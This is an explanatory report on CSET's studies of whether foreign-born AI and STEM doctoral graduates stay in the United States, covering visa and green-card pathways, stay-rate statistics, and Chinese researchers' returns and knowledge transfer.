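# CSET research on keeping foreign-born AI talent in the United States

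## What did CSET study, and how does a foreign student come to stay in the United States?

In 2019 researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, studied whether foreign students who earn doctorates in artificial intelligence at American universities stay in the country. They reported that December that around 90 percent took a job in the United States after graduating and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. The researchers doubted that this would last without changes to immigration law, because the legal route from student to permanent resident had become slower while other countries were making theirs easier.

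CSET opened in January 2019 at Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service to study how emerging technologies affect security, and planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing. Six people did most of its work on foreign graduates. Remco Zwetsloot, a research fellow, and James Dunham, a data scientist, contributed to nearly all the statistical studies. Zachary Arnold and Tina Huang worked on immigration policy, Catherine Aiken was first author of two survey reports, and Jack Corrigan, a research analyst, was first author of the last study, in 2022.

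The matter seemed urgent because American AI depended heavily on these students. About two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programs came from abroad, by CSET's count, and the number of domestic students in those programs had not grown since 1990. Many in Washington believed that foreign students were increasingly going home. Zwetsloot described the alarm in *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness*, an article for the political science site Good Authority. Yolanda Gil, a senior computer scientist, had written on behalf of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that foreign PhD graduates were leaving "in larger numbers than before", and others feared a drain to China in particular. They usually cited a Chinese education ministry count of returning students, which combined all host countries, degrees and subjects and so could not show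 what people with American AI doctorates were doing.

CSET's main work on the question consists of seven reports. Two appeared in September 2019. *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* (Arnold, Heston and colleagues, 2019) examined which parts of the immigration system most harmed the AI industry, using agency data and background discussions with people in AI and immigration. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) compiled published figures on the supply of AI workers and listed what researchers still had to find out. In December 2019, Zwetsloot, Dunham, Arnold and Huang published *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*. To learn who stays and why, they collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates and analyzed 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals.

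*Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, April 2020) widened the scope to science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). It examined how plans to stay differed by field and nationality, using the Survey of Earned Doctorates (SED), the National Science Foundation's yearly census of new US doctorate holders. The intention-to-stay rate is the share of foreign graduates who say in the survey, around graduation, that they will live in the United States in the following year.

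CSET's next two reports drew on one survey. CSET had emailed 2,325 people with recent doctorates from top-ranked AI programs, including Americans, and 254 of them (11 percent) completed the questionnaire. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, June 2020) examines what these graduates want from a job. *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, September 2020) covers which visas they had held and why some had left the United States.

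Finally, *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) examined how many foreign graduates still lived in the United States years later. It used the Survey of Doctorate Recipients (SDR), which the National Science Foundation conducts about every two years with a sample of people who hold US research doctorates. The result is a true stay rate, the share of a group of foreign graduates who live in the United States at a stated time after graduating. It covers STEM as a whole, not AI alone.

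### From student visa to citizenship

To stay in the country, a foreign student must move through a series of legal statuses. The rules below are as CSET described them between 2019 and 2022, and some have since changed.

Most foreign students arrive on an F-1 visa. A university decides whether to admit them, and an American consular officer abroad decides whether to issue the visa. The law sets no yearly limit on these visas, and holders may stay until they finish their studies, including any further degrees. But even a student well into a degree can be unable to return after a trip abroad. Arnold and colleagues mention a Chinese-born doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a leading researcher in materials science, who reportedly had to suspend his work after officials denied him reentry.

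After finishing a degree, a foreign student can work while still in F-1 status through Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lasts one year or, in STEM fields, up to three. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides most applications made inside the country, grants OPT. There is no yearly limit on the number of grants, and applying requires less from both the graduate and the employer than other work statuses do. Of 69 non-citizens working in the United States who gave Aiken and colleagues their visa history, 58 had held OPT at some point. A graduate who has found no other status by the time OPT runs out must generally leave or enroll for another degree.

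The usual next status is the H-1B visa, a temporary work visa for skilled jobs. An employer has to file the petition for the graduate, and USCIS decides on it. The status lasts three years and can be extended once for three more. Congress allows 85,000 new H-1B workers a year under the cap, of whom 20,000 must hold a master's degree or higher from a US university. Employers request far more workers than that, so USCIS runs a lottery.

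One large technology company said it won the H-1B lottery only 50 to 60 percent of the time, according to Arnold and colleagues. A STEM graduate on three years of OPT can enter up to three times. If the draws were independent and the odds stayed at that level, 6 to 13 percent of graduates who entered three times would lose every time. In late 2018, Intel was relying on OPT to keep more than a thousand employees who had lost that year's lottery.

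Universities and certain other employers, mostly nonprofits, are exempt from the H-1B cap, which matters a good deal for PhDs because many of them take academic posts. Other visas are narrower. The J-1 is for visiting scholars and postdoctoral researchers, but its holders generally have to go home for two years before changing to a status such as the H-1B, unless they get a waiver. The O-1 is for people of "extraordinary ability", and applicants must submit extensive evidence of awards, publications and patents.

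For most graduates, a green card, or permanent residency, also requires an employer's sponsorship. The employer normally has to get the Department of Labor to certify that no qualified American is available for the job, and then petitions USCIS. The State Department allots places under yearly limits, which the Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Employment-Based Immigration and the Per-country Ceiling* describes. Most people with graduate degrees apply in the second preference category, EB-2, which has about 40,000 places a year. EB-1, which includes outstanding researchers, and EB-3, which is open to college graduates, are about the same size.

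The route is most fragile at this stage. Small companies often lack the money and lawyers to sponsor anyone, and workers who change jobs while waiting may lose their place in the queue. The queue may be very long because of the per-country cap, which limits people from any one country to 7 percent of a year's green cards. H-1B holders in the queue can keep extending their visas past the sixth year, so a long wait does not by itself force them out, but they remain dependent on an employer until it ends.

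After five years with a green card, or three in some cases, a resident can apply to USCIS for citizenship. An applicant who fails the English and civics test or has spent too long abroad normally keeps the green card and may try again. Some residents never apply and renew the card every ten years. Citizens can hold defense and government jobs that are closed to other residents. Chinese graduates who become citizens must give up their Chinese nationality, because Chinese law does not permit dual nationality.

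### How far earlier graduates had come

Corrigan and colleagues worked out where foreign STEM PhD graduates stood on this route in February 2017.

| Year of doctorate | Left the United States | Temporary residents | Green card holders | Naturalized citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 19% | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| 2008–2011 | 24% | 15% | 46% | 16% |
| 2004–2007 | 25% | 6% | 39% | 30% |
| 2000–2003 | 27% | 2% | 23% | 48% |

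The columns, read from top to bottom, roughly show a typical graduate's path from a work visa to a green card after some years, and then to citizenship. But the table covers four different groups on one date, and the older groups faced different rules and shorter queues.

Most people in the older groups had either secured permanent status or left. Of the roughly 80,000 foreigners who earned STEM doctorates between 2000 and 2007, about 56,000 (70 percent) had become permanent residents or citizens. Only about 3,400 were still on temporary visas, and the rest had left the country. Among those still in the United States, about 94 percent had permanent status. The figures can't show how many of those who left had wanted to stay but couldn't get through one of the steps, and how many had always planned to go home.

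Indian graduates took longer than Chinese graduates to become permanent residents. Among the 2004–2007 graduates, 12 percent of Indians were still temporary residents in 2017, compared with 5 percent of Chinese. Corrigan and colleagues attribute this largely to the per-country cap on green cards, and they expected longer delays for later classes. Everyone in the Indian queue in 2021 had applied in 2010 or later, so the 2017 data mostly don't reflect the delay.

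### What the per-country cap does to the wait

The State Department's *Visa Bulletin January 2026* (2026) puts the yearly number of employment-based green cards at no less than 140,000. In April 2021, according to Corrigan and colleagues, more than 380,000 Indians alone had approved applications and were waiting for a green card.

- 7 percent of 140,000 = 9,800 places a year
- 380,000 ÷ 9,800 = about 39 years

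The law applies the 7 percent limit to family and employment green cards combined, which made the limit 25,620 per country in fiscal 2026. The 9,800 is India's proportionate share of the employment green cards.

The 39-year estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. The 380,000 comes from a government count of approved petitions, each of which represents one worker, but spouses and children also count against the 9,800 places. Arnold and colleagues note that spouses and children received 54 percent of the green cards in the three main employment categories in fiscal 2017. If the share were the same for Indians, only about 4,500 workers a year would get green cards, and clearing the queue would take about 84 years.

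Unused green cards can shorten the wait. Family-sponsored green cards left unclaimed in one year are added to the employment total for the next, as Immigration Road's *U.S. Immigration Numerical Limits and Caps* explains. During the pandemic this raised the employment total to about 262,000 in one year, though the government failed to issue them all, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thousands of Worker Green Cards Went Unused Amid Pandemic Delays*. At 7 percent of that total every year, the queue would clear in 21 years. Within a category, places left unclaimed by the rest of the world can also go to the people who have waited longest, even if their country has reached its cap. The queue also shrinks when applicants give up or die before their turn comes.

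CSET's December 2019 report cited a study that estimated a wait of around 50 years for an Indian with an AI doctorate who was sponsored that year. The 2022 brief cites David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who estimated upwards of 80 years for an Indian who applied in 2020 in the second or third category, and more than a decade for a Chinese applicant. The simple division gives a shorter wait than both Indian estimates, and the version with families comes close to the higher one. That agreement shouldn't count for much, because all of these numbers depend on the law and applicants' habits staying the same for decades, which is unlikely. But even the most generous version of the calculation here gives a wait of two decades.

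The State Department's monthly cutoff dates show how long the people now at the front of the line have waited. In December 2026 the EB-2 cutoff for India was November 1, 2013, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026), so only Indians whose applications dated from before then could receive a green card in that category. A month earlier, the cutoff was October 2021 for China and April 2025 for most other countries, according to NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases June 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) reported that India had used up its EB-2 places for the fiscal year by the end of May 2026, so nobody else in that line could get a green card before October.

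## How many foreign-born graduates stay?

About three-quarters of the foreigners who earn science and engineering doctorates in the United States still live there five years later. The share may be somewhat higher in AI, where CSET put it above 80 percent. There is no sign of a decline up to 2023, but the data stop before the policy changes of 2025 and 2026. They also cover only PhDs, a small minority of the foreigners with American AI degrees.

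### The careers of AI graduates

For its 2019 report, CSET had to build its own list of AI graduates. Aiken and colleagues, who used the same data for their survey, describe the method. CSET searched for dissertations that contained any of 100 keywords common in AI and machine learning, then removed false matches by hand. It concentrated on the 20 universities that *U.S. News & World Report* ranked highest in AI. It also read the CVs of people who had graduated between 2014 and 2018 and recorded where they had gone to work.

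In the first five years after the doctorate, the share of foreign graduates in the United States ranged from 92 down to 82 percent. According to CSET, it was above 90 percent for graduates from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and around 75 percent for Europeans. Zwetsloot pointed out in Good Authority that the class of 2018 stayed at about the same rate as the class of 2014, so there was no sign of the feared exodus in graduates' first jobs.

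The five-year figure is based on only some of the 2,000 careers, because only the class of 2014 had been out of university for five years by 2019. If the classes were about equal in size, each had about 400 people, including Americans, and perhaps 150 to 270 of them were foreign. A difference of 15 people would then change the rate by five to ten percentage points.

A search of CVs also misses people who leave no trace online, and those who go abroad may be harder to find. When CSET looked for graduates' email addresses, 17 percent of the people whose address it couldn't find were working in China, compared with 1 percent of those whose address it found. CSET knew where these people worked, so its career data included at least some of those who were hard to reach. But if the data missed one in ten foreign graduates, and half of those had left the United States, a measured stay rate of 90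 percent would correspond to a true rate of 86 percent.

Nationality is another weak point, because CVs seldom give it. CSET's data recorded where people had studied as undergraduates, which researchers often use as a proxy for nationality. In the survey, 112 respondents were born outside the United States but only 97 had taken their first degree abroad, so the proxy counts some immigrants as Americans. These immigrants came to the country young and are probably more likely to stay, so leaving them out would slightly understate the stay rate.

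The survey offers a rough check on the career data. Aiken and colleagues found that 83 percent of respondents worked in the United States and called this similar to the 2019 finding. But more than half of the respondents were American citizens. Of the 109 who were not, 76, or 70 percent, worked in the United States. The career histories are still better evidence, because they don't depend on who answers an email. Only 11 percent answered this one, and academics were overrepresented. Still, the lower share among noncitizens is a reason not to treat "more than 80 percent" as a precise figure.

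### Plans at graduation

The Survey of Earned Doctorates is a census, so it doesn't have this coverage problem. When CSET used it, the survey went to about 55,000 people a year, and more than 90 percent responded.

For 2017, Zwetsloot and colleagues found an intention-to-stay rate of 87 percent in computer science, 86 in biology and 85 in engineering. It was lower in the physical sciences (81 percent), mathematics (79), the health sciences (73) and agriculture (69). In all seven fields the rate had held steady or risen slightly since 2000.

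These answers cover only the next year. A graduate who has accepted a two-year research post in Boston and plans to return to Seoul afterward counts as intending to stay. Among 2016–2019 science and engineering graduates on temporary visas, 75 percent planned to stay but only about 50 percent had a definite job or research post in the United States, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026).

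Zwetsloot and colleagues answered this worry by noting that intentions correlate strongly with where people later live. Chinese and Indian graduates, for example, rank near the top both in planning to stay and in staying. That is true, but stated plans could still overstate or understate the share of graduates who stay. Later data from the National Science Board allow a comparison of plans and outcomes for nearly the same graduating classes.

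| Citizenship | Planned to stay (2016–2019 graduates) | Living in the United States in 2023 (2017–2019 graduates) |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 92% | 97% |
| India | 88% | 86% |
| China | 82% | 83% |
| Taiwan | 80% | 68% |
| South Korea | 68% | 50% |
| Canada | 65% | 59% |
| Turkey | 65% | 53% |
| All countries | 75% | 73% |

For all countries together, the share of graduates who planned to stay was close to the share who did. The planned share was too high by about 18 percentage points for South Koreans and 12 for Turks and Taiwanese. The close match in the total is partly luck, because the first column counts people who didn't report their plans as planning to leave, which lowers the planned share. For the same reason, the board's intention-to-stay rate for computer science is about 82 percent, while CSET's is 87. In computer science and mathematics combined, about 79 percent of the 2016–2019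 graduates planned to stay, and 75 percent of the 2017–2019 graduates were in the United States in 2023.

### Where graduates lived years later

The 2022 brief avoided relying on graduates' stated intentions by using the Survey of Doctorate Recipients. The 2017 round went to 124,580 people, about 11 percent of everyone with an American research doctorate in science, engineering or health. Corrigan and colleagues found that 77 percent of the roughly 178,000 foreigners who had earned STEM doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were living in the United States in February 2017. The rate varied little by field, from 74 percent in the physical sciences to 76 percent in both the life sciences and computer science and mathematics, and 79 percent in engineering. Outside STEM it was 55 percent.

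The 77 percent figure covers sixteen graduating classes, all measured on one date. Some of these people had finished less than two years before and others about seventeen years before, so it isn't a stay rate after any fixed number of years. Comparing the classes doesn't show how fast graduates leave either, because other differences between classes affect their stay rates. The class of 2003 had a stay rate of 65 percent, while the class of 2000 had a rate of 79 percent despite having three more years to leave. Corrigan and colleagues link such differences to the economy, with more graduates leaving after the dot-com crash and again after the recession of the late 2000s. Graduates who left and came back are also counted as having stayed.

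CSET had first run the analysis on the newer 2019 round, but set those data aside after the National Science Foundation warned that graduates living abroad had responded less often. If, for example, 77 percent of graduates live in the United States, and 70 percent of them respond but only 50 percent of those abroad do, then 82 percent of the responses come from inside the country. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to the responses from abroad, but they need a good idea of how many nonrespondents live there. The 2019 data also gave about 77 percent overall, but the foundation's warning was mainly about small groups, such as graduates from a single country, which CSET wanted to report on.

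Nationality matters a great deal to the total. Chinese graduates made up 31 percent of the group and 90 percent of them had stayed. Indians made up 16 percent, with a stay rate of 87 percent, and everyone else 53 percent, with a rate of 66. The overall rate is the average of the three, weighted by size:

- China: 0.31 × 90 = 27.9
- India: 0.16 × 87 = 13.9
- all other countries: 0.53 × 66 = 35.0
- total: 76.8, or about 77 percent

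If the Chinese share fell from 31 to 21 percent, other countries made up the difference, and graduates of every nationality stayed at the same rates as before, the overall stay rate would be 18.9 + 13.9 + 41.6, or about 74 percent. The drop could be misread as a decline in America's ability to keep foreign talent, when it came only from the change in graduates' nationalities.

Shifts in the mix of countries can hide a change in the stay rate as well as create one. The "all other countries" group includes Iranians, nearly all of whom stay. Their share of foreign STEM graduates grew from about 1 percent in 2000–2005 to 5 percent in 2012–2017, which alone would have raised the group's stay rate.

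### Has the rate fallen?

The newest government figure is lower than CSET's. Of the 44,450 people who earned science and engineering doctorates on temporary visas in the academic years 2017 to 2019, 73 percent lived in the United States in 2023, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025). The center, which is the National Science Foundation's statistics office, runs both surveys. In order of publication, the headline figures seem to fall from 90 percent to 73 percent.

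| Stay rate | Graduates covered | When they were counted |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | Foreign AI PhDs, top-ranked programs, 2014–2018 | First job |
| More than 80% | Foreign AI PhDs, top-ranked programs, class of 2014 | Five years after graduating |
| 77% | Foreign STEM PhDs, 2000–2015 | February 2017, up to 17 years after graduating |
| 73% | Science and engineering PhDs on temporary visas, 2017–2019 | February 2023, about five years after graduating |

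These figures do not form a trend. The first two come from the same source but measure different times after graduation, and a stay rate normally drops as people have more time to leave. The third covers every STEM field and includes much older graduates. The 73 percent figure also includes social scientists, whom CSET left out and only 49 percent of whom stayed. Without those 5,750 social scientists, about 29,800 of 38,700 graduates were in the country, or 77 percent.

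The fairest comparison is between people who finished their degrees the same number of years earlier. In CSET's yearly figures, about 78 percent of the foreign STEM graduates of 2011–2013 were in the United States in early 2017, roughly three to six years after they finished. The comparable figure for 2023 is the 77 percent calculated above. The two sources may define a foreign graduate slightly differently, so the one-point difference isn't meaningful. In the National Science Board's own series, which includes the social sciences, the five-year rate rose slightly, from 71 percent in 2021 to 73 percent in 2023.

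But graduates keep leaving after the first few years. In early 2017, about 80 percent of the foreign STEM graduates of 2012–2014 were in the United States. By 2023, the share for the academic years 2012 to 2014 was 68 percent, or about 71 percent without the social sciences. Differences in definition could explain some of the drop, but probably not all nine points between 80 and 71 percent.

Indian graduates seem to account for a good part of the decline. In 2017, 86 percent of those who graduated in 2012–2013 and 94 percent of those who graduated in 2014–2015 were still in the United States. In 2023, the rate for 2012–2014 graduates was 75 percent. Corrigan and colleagues had warned that more Indians might leave if the green card queue persisted. The figures are consistent with that warning, but they don't show why anyone left.

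Stated plans show no sign of a decline either. Across all doctoral fields, 72 percent of graduates on temporary visas intended to stay in 2018, 71 percent in 2021 and 76 percent in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*. Some of the increase came from African graduates. Among Nigerians, the largest African group, the rate rose from 76 to 90 percent.

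### Following scientists through their publications

Surveys record where people are on one date and have trouble reaching those who have moved abroad. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by tracing graduates through the papers they published. The study started with about 800,000 STEM dissertations from American universities between 1980 and 2019. A machine-learning model matched each dissertation's author to later scientific papers by comparing texts, citations and names. In tests, 97 percent of its matches were correct, and it found 86 percent of the true ones. Since papers list the author's institution, the matches show which country a person was working in and when that changed.

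About 10 percent of the scientists had left the United States five years after the doctorate, 20 percent after ten years and 25 percent after fifteen. These rates had been roughly stable for decades. Among scientists who wrote AI-related dissertations and graduated in the 2000s, between 20 and 30 percent had left within fifteen years.

These numbers cover all graduates, including Americans, most of whom never leave, so subtracting them from 100 doesn't give a stay rate comparable to CSET's. Shvadron and colleagues note that the number of emigrants equals about a quarter of the number of foreign graduates after five years and about half after fifteen. If every emigrant were foreign, the stay rate for foreign graduates would be about 75 percent after five years and about 50 percent after fifteen. Some emigrants are American, so the true rates must be higher.

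The five-year result agrees well with the surveys, but the fifteen-year result does not. In CSET's data, only 27 percent of the foreigners who graduated in 2000–2003 were abroad in 2017, so American emigration could explain the gap only if a great many Americans had left. One likely reason for the gap is that Shvadron and colleagues counted only people with at least five papers. A foreign graduate who joins an American company and stops publishing drops out of their data, and around 60 percent of the AI graduates in CSET's 2019 study went to companies. The surveys probably overstate the stay rate, because they reach fewer people abroad. The long-term stay rate for all foreign STEM graduates is therefore likely between 50 and 73 percent.

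Their study also gives some indication of how much the United States loses when a scientist leaves. American patent owners accounted for about 70 percent of patent citations to papers that emigrants had written before leaving. For papers written after the move, the American share was still about 50 percent.

### Nothing yet on 2025 and 2026

All of this evidence predates the immigration policies of 2025 and 2026. The 2023 stay rates are as of February 1 of that year. The newest answers about plans come from people who graduated between July 2023 and June 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The five-year emigration rates end with the class of 2019. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2025 won't appear in a five-year stay rate until about 2030.

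The early signs are of fewer arrivals rather than more departures. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies, reports that foreign enrollment in science and engineering fell 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the number of Indian master's students dropped by 24 percent. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) reports that applications from abroad and offers of admission for fall 2026 fell again at the master's and doctoral levels. Stay rates don't measure this loss. If a fifth fewer students come and 77 percent of them stay as before, the country keeps a fifth fewer graduates, but the stay rate does not change.

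### The missing master's graduates

The largest gap is that every stay rate so far covers only PhDs, although CSET counted about 44,000 foreign master's graduates a year in AI-related fields, against 3,000 PhDs. Corrigan and colleagues knew of no organization that collected such data on people with master's or bachelor's degrees. Two years earlier, Zwetsloot had argued that the National Science Foundation could easily extend its surveys to master's students.

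The one indirect estimate is from June 2024, when Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, divided the number of foreign graduates whom a government survey found living in the United States in 2021 by the number of degrees that universities had awarded to foreign students between 2012 and 2020. By this estimate, 17 percent of bachelor's graduates, half of master's graduates and three-quarters of PhD graduates had stayed. The PhD figure is close to the direct measurements, which gives the method some support.

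The estimate for master's graduates is less reliable. The survey counts people only by their latest degree, so someone who earned a master's and then a doctorate is included in the master's degrees awarded but not in the master's graduates who stayed, which makes the rate too low. The estimate also covers all subjects, and AI graduates may well find it easier than most to get an employer to sponsor them.

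If half of AI master's graduates stay, that is 22,000 people a year, compared with roughly 2,400 PhDs. An error of seven percentage points in the master's stay rate would be more people than all the foreign AI PhDs who graduate in a year.

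## Do Chinese-born AI researchers stay, and does that settle the security question?

CSET found that about nine in ten Chinese-born researchers with American AI doctorates were still in the United States after five years, and later studies have found no mass return to China. These findings don't settle the security question, because knowledge can reach China without anyone moving there, and even a few people moving back may matter a great deal.

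### The reverse brain drain

By 2018 the belief that Chinese scientists were going home in large numbers, a "reverse brain drain", had reached the Pentagon. In *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, a report for the military's Defense Innovation Unit, Brown and Singh (2018) estimated that a quarter of STEM graduate students were Chinese citizens. They wrote that since these graduates had no visas to remain, "nearly all will take their knowledge and skills back to China". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2019), a Washington think tank, repeated the claim.

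Brown and Singh gave no figures on where graduates had gone. They inferred from the visa rules that graduates had left, but that inference is wrong because a graduate can move from a student visa to OPT and then to an H-1B. Zwetsloot called their statement incorrect in Good Authority. He was also unpersuaded by the Chinese education ministry's figures, which showed eight students returning in 2018 for every ten who went abroad, up from one in ten in the early 2000s. The ministry counted about 500,000 returnees that year, while American universities were awarding only about 5,000 STEM doctorates a year to Chinese students. Even if all those PhDs had gone home, they would have made up only about 1 percent of the returnees.

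### CSET's figures for Chinese graduates

CSET estimated that 91 percent of Chinese AI PhDs were still in the United States five years after graduating. Like CSET's other five-year figures, this one is based only on the class of 2014. If Chinese students made up 37 percent of the foreign graduates in that class, as they did of foreign computer science PhDs in general, there were perhaps 55 to 100 of them. Five more departures would then have lowered the rate by five to nine points.

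The larger surveys had similar results, though. The 2017 survey of 2000–2015 STEM graduates also found a stay rate of 90 percent among Chinese graduates. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that the share of Chinese STEM PhDs who intended to stay fell from 95 percent for 2000–2005 to 91 percent for 2006–2011 and 87 percent for 2012–2017. Most of the decline came before 2010, after which the rate held steady in most fields. In computer science it rose slightly, to nearly 95 percent in 2016–2017, although incomplete data for 2018 put it at 90 percent.

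The drop from 95 to 87 percent means that the share of graduates who did not plan to stay more than doubled, from 5 to 13 percent. The number of Chinese graduates also grew, from about 2,700 to 4,600 a year, so the number planning to leave rose from roughly 140 a year to 600. Zwetsloot (2020), in *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition*, pointed out that the number of returnees can rise even when the rate of return is constant, because more students come. That explains only part of the increase here, since at a constant 5 percent about 230 a year would have planned to leave. People who noticed more Chinese scientists going home may well have been right, but most of the change in the rate had happened a decade before the alarm in Washington.

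Leaving the United States also doesn't mean going to China. CSET found that most foreign AI PhDs who left went to American allies and partners, such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea. Two of its figures put a ceiling on the flow to China:

- fewer than 20 percent of foreign AI PhDs left within five years
- fewer than 20 percent of those who left went to China
- 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so fewer than 4 percent of the total went to China

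About 3,000 foreign AI PhDs graduate each year, so that is fewer than 120 people per class. The two figures may not cover exactly the same graduates, and CSET had trouble tracing people in China. But even if it missed as many of them as it found, the share would still be below 8 percent.

The 4 percent is a share of all foreign graduates, most of whom aren't Chinese and had little reason to go to China. Among Chinese graduates, 9 percent left the United States, so at most 9 percent went to China. The two figures are consistent. If 37 percent of foreign graduates were Chinese and 9 percent of them left, then Chinese graduates who returned home made up at most about 3 percent of all foreign graduates.

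### Have more left since then?

The newest government figure is lower. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports that 83 percent of the Chinese graduates of 2017–2019 lived in the United States in 2023.

This rate isn't directly comparable with CSET's 90 percent because it includes graduates from Hong Kong and, like the overall 73 percent, social scientists. If 13 percent of the Chinese group were social scientists, as among all graduates, and they stayed no more often than other social scientists, the rate for the remaining Chinese graduates would be about 88 percent.

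The stay rate probably did fall over a longer period. More than nine in ten Chinese who earned science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026). A drop to 83 percent is about what one would expect given the earlier fall in stated plans to stay.

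For AI in particular, the best later evidence is Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In an older sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang found that six years later, 87 of these 100 were still at American institutions, 10 were in China and 3 were in other countries.

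Those six years included long visa delays, the pandemic and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed, so 87 is a high number. With only 100 people, the margin of error is about seven points either way. The group also excluded anyone who had gone home before 2019, so the figure isn't a stay rate for graduates.

Two other studies seem to show the opposite. The Stanford center reports that the number of scientists returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and that more than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees over the period came from the United States. The underlying study tracked scientists who published in highly selective journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. It identified ethnically Chinese scientists by their names and counted a return whenever one switched from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. The study doesn't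 cover AI, and it shows a rise in the number of returnees, not in the share of scientists abroad who return.

The second study concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese company that develops AI models. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution and Stanford (June 2026) traced the careers of the 356 researchers who wrote its seven main papers. Eighty had worked or studied at an American institution, and most of them were in China by 2026. Thirteen had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of them had also returned to China.

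Johnston and Zegart's study is useful evidence about who built DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't measure how many Chinese graduates return to China. It sampled researchers named on DeepSeek's papers, so a Chinese graduate who took a job at Google and stayed there would almost never appear in it. Even if nine in ten graduates stayed in America, a study of this kind would still find mostly returnees.

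### Researchers who never came

Whether US-trained Chinese researchers leave, whether fewer now come to the United States, and whether China can train its own are separate questions. A country can keep nearly everyone it trains and still fall behind if the next generation studies elsewhere.

Successive surveys of NeurIPS authors give some idea of the change. The latest, Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. The first two columns below come from that survey and, for 2019, from Sheehan and Zhuang. The last column is derived from the other two.

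| Conference | Authors with a first degree from China | Share of these working or studying in China | Those outside China, as a share of all authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 20% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 18% |

As the last column shows, Chinese-educated researchers working abroad made up about the same share of the conference in 2025 as in 2019, and since the conference has grown, there are probably more of them. The drop in the middle column looks like a collapse in America's ability to attract Chinese researchers, but nearly all the change comes from people working in China, whose share of all authors rose from about 11 to 39 percent. Some of these people will have returned from abroad, but the survey figures don't separate them from those who never left. The earlier samples were also much smaller.

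In 2025 the United States was still gaining far more researchers than it lost, with 30 Chinese-educated authors working in America for every American-educated author working in China, down from 46 in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the growing tendency to stay in China partly to a booming job market there and partly to tighter American visa rules, the only one of the two causes that Washington controls.

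There is also good evidence that China can train its own AI researchers. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose affiliations Johnston and Zegart could establish, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. In the core group of 31 who worked on all seven papers, only 10 had, so foreign experience may still matter for top researchers.

An earlier edition of the study, Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, compared DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people behind the system card for OpenAI's o1 model. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, and the median OpenAI author had 338. The gap is not large, though citations are a crude measure. Even if every Chinese student with an American doctorate stayed in the United States, a laboratory could still recruit most of its staff from Chinese universities.

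### How knowledge reaches China without people moving

The security objection doesn't depend on researchers returning to China. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang 2019), a CSET report, describes dozens of ways China obtains foreign research. Hannas and Chang judge that most of the practices that matter for AI are legal, and that many transfers, possibly most, go unmonitored. Chinese companies open laboratories in America, buy startups and sponsor joint research. Professional associations of Chinese engineers, some of which claim more than 10,000 members, work with consulates that arrange investments and research partnerships. Hundreds of government talent programs offer money for expertise, and some don't require the expert to return to China.

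Some programs let a scientist keep a post abroad and send information to China, an arrangement known as "two bases". Zwetsloot recounts in CSET's *The U.S. Needs Multilateral Initiatives to Counter Chinese Tech Transfer* (2020) that Deng Xiaoping, who opened China to the world from 1978, expected 90 percent of the students who went abroad to return. Only a small fraction did. Because so many stayed abroad, the Communist Party began encouraging them in the 1990s and 2000s to serve China from there. This history makes a high stay rate less reassuring. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, 2020), which advises Congress, also described organizations that pass on know-how from Chinese scholars who remain overseas.

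Even a small number of returnees can have a large effect. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went back, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. In July 2026 the company released Kimi K3, which ranked alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). The newspaper says he returned after his doctorate in 2019, while Sheehan and Zhuang say he returned in 2023. Of the other nine, one also founded a company, two took leading positions at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities.

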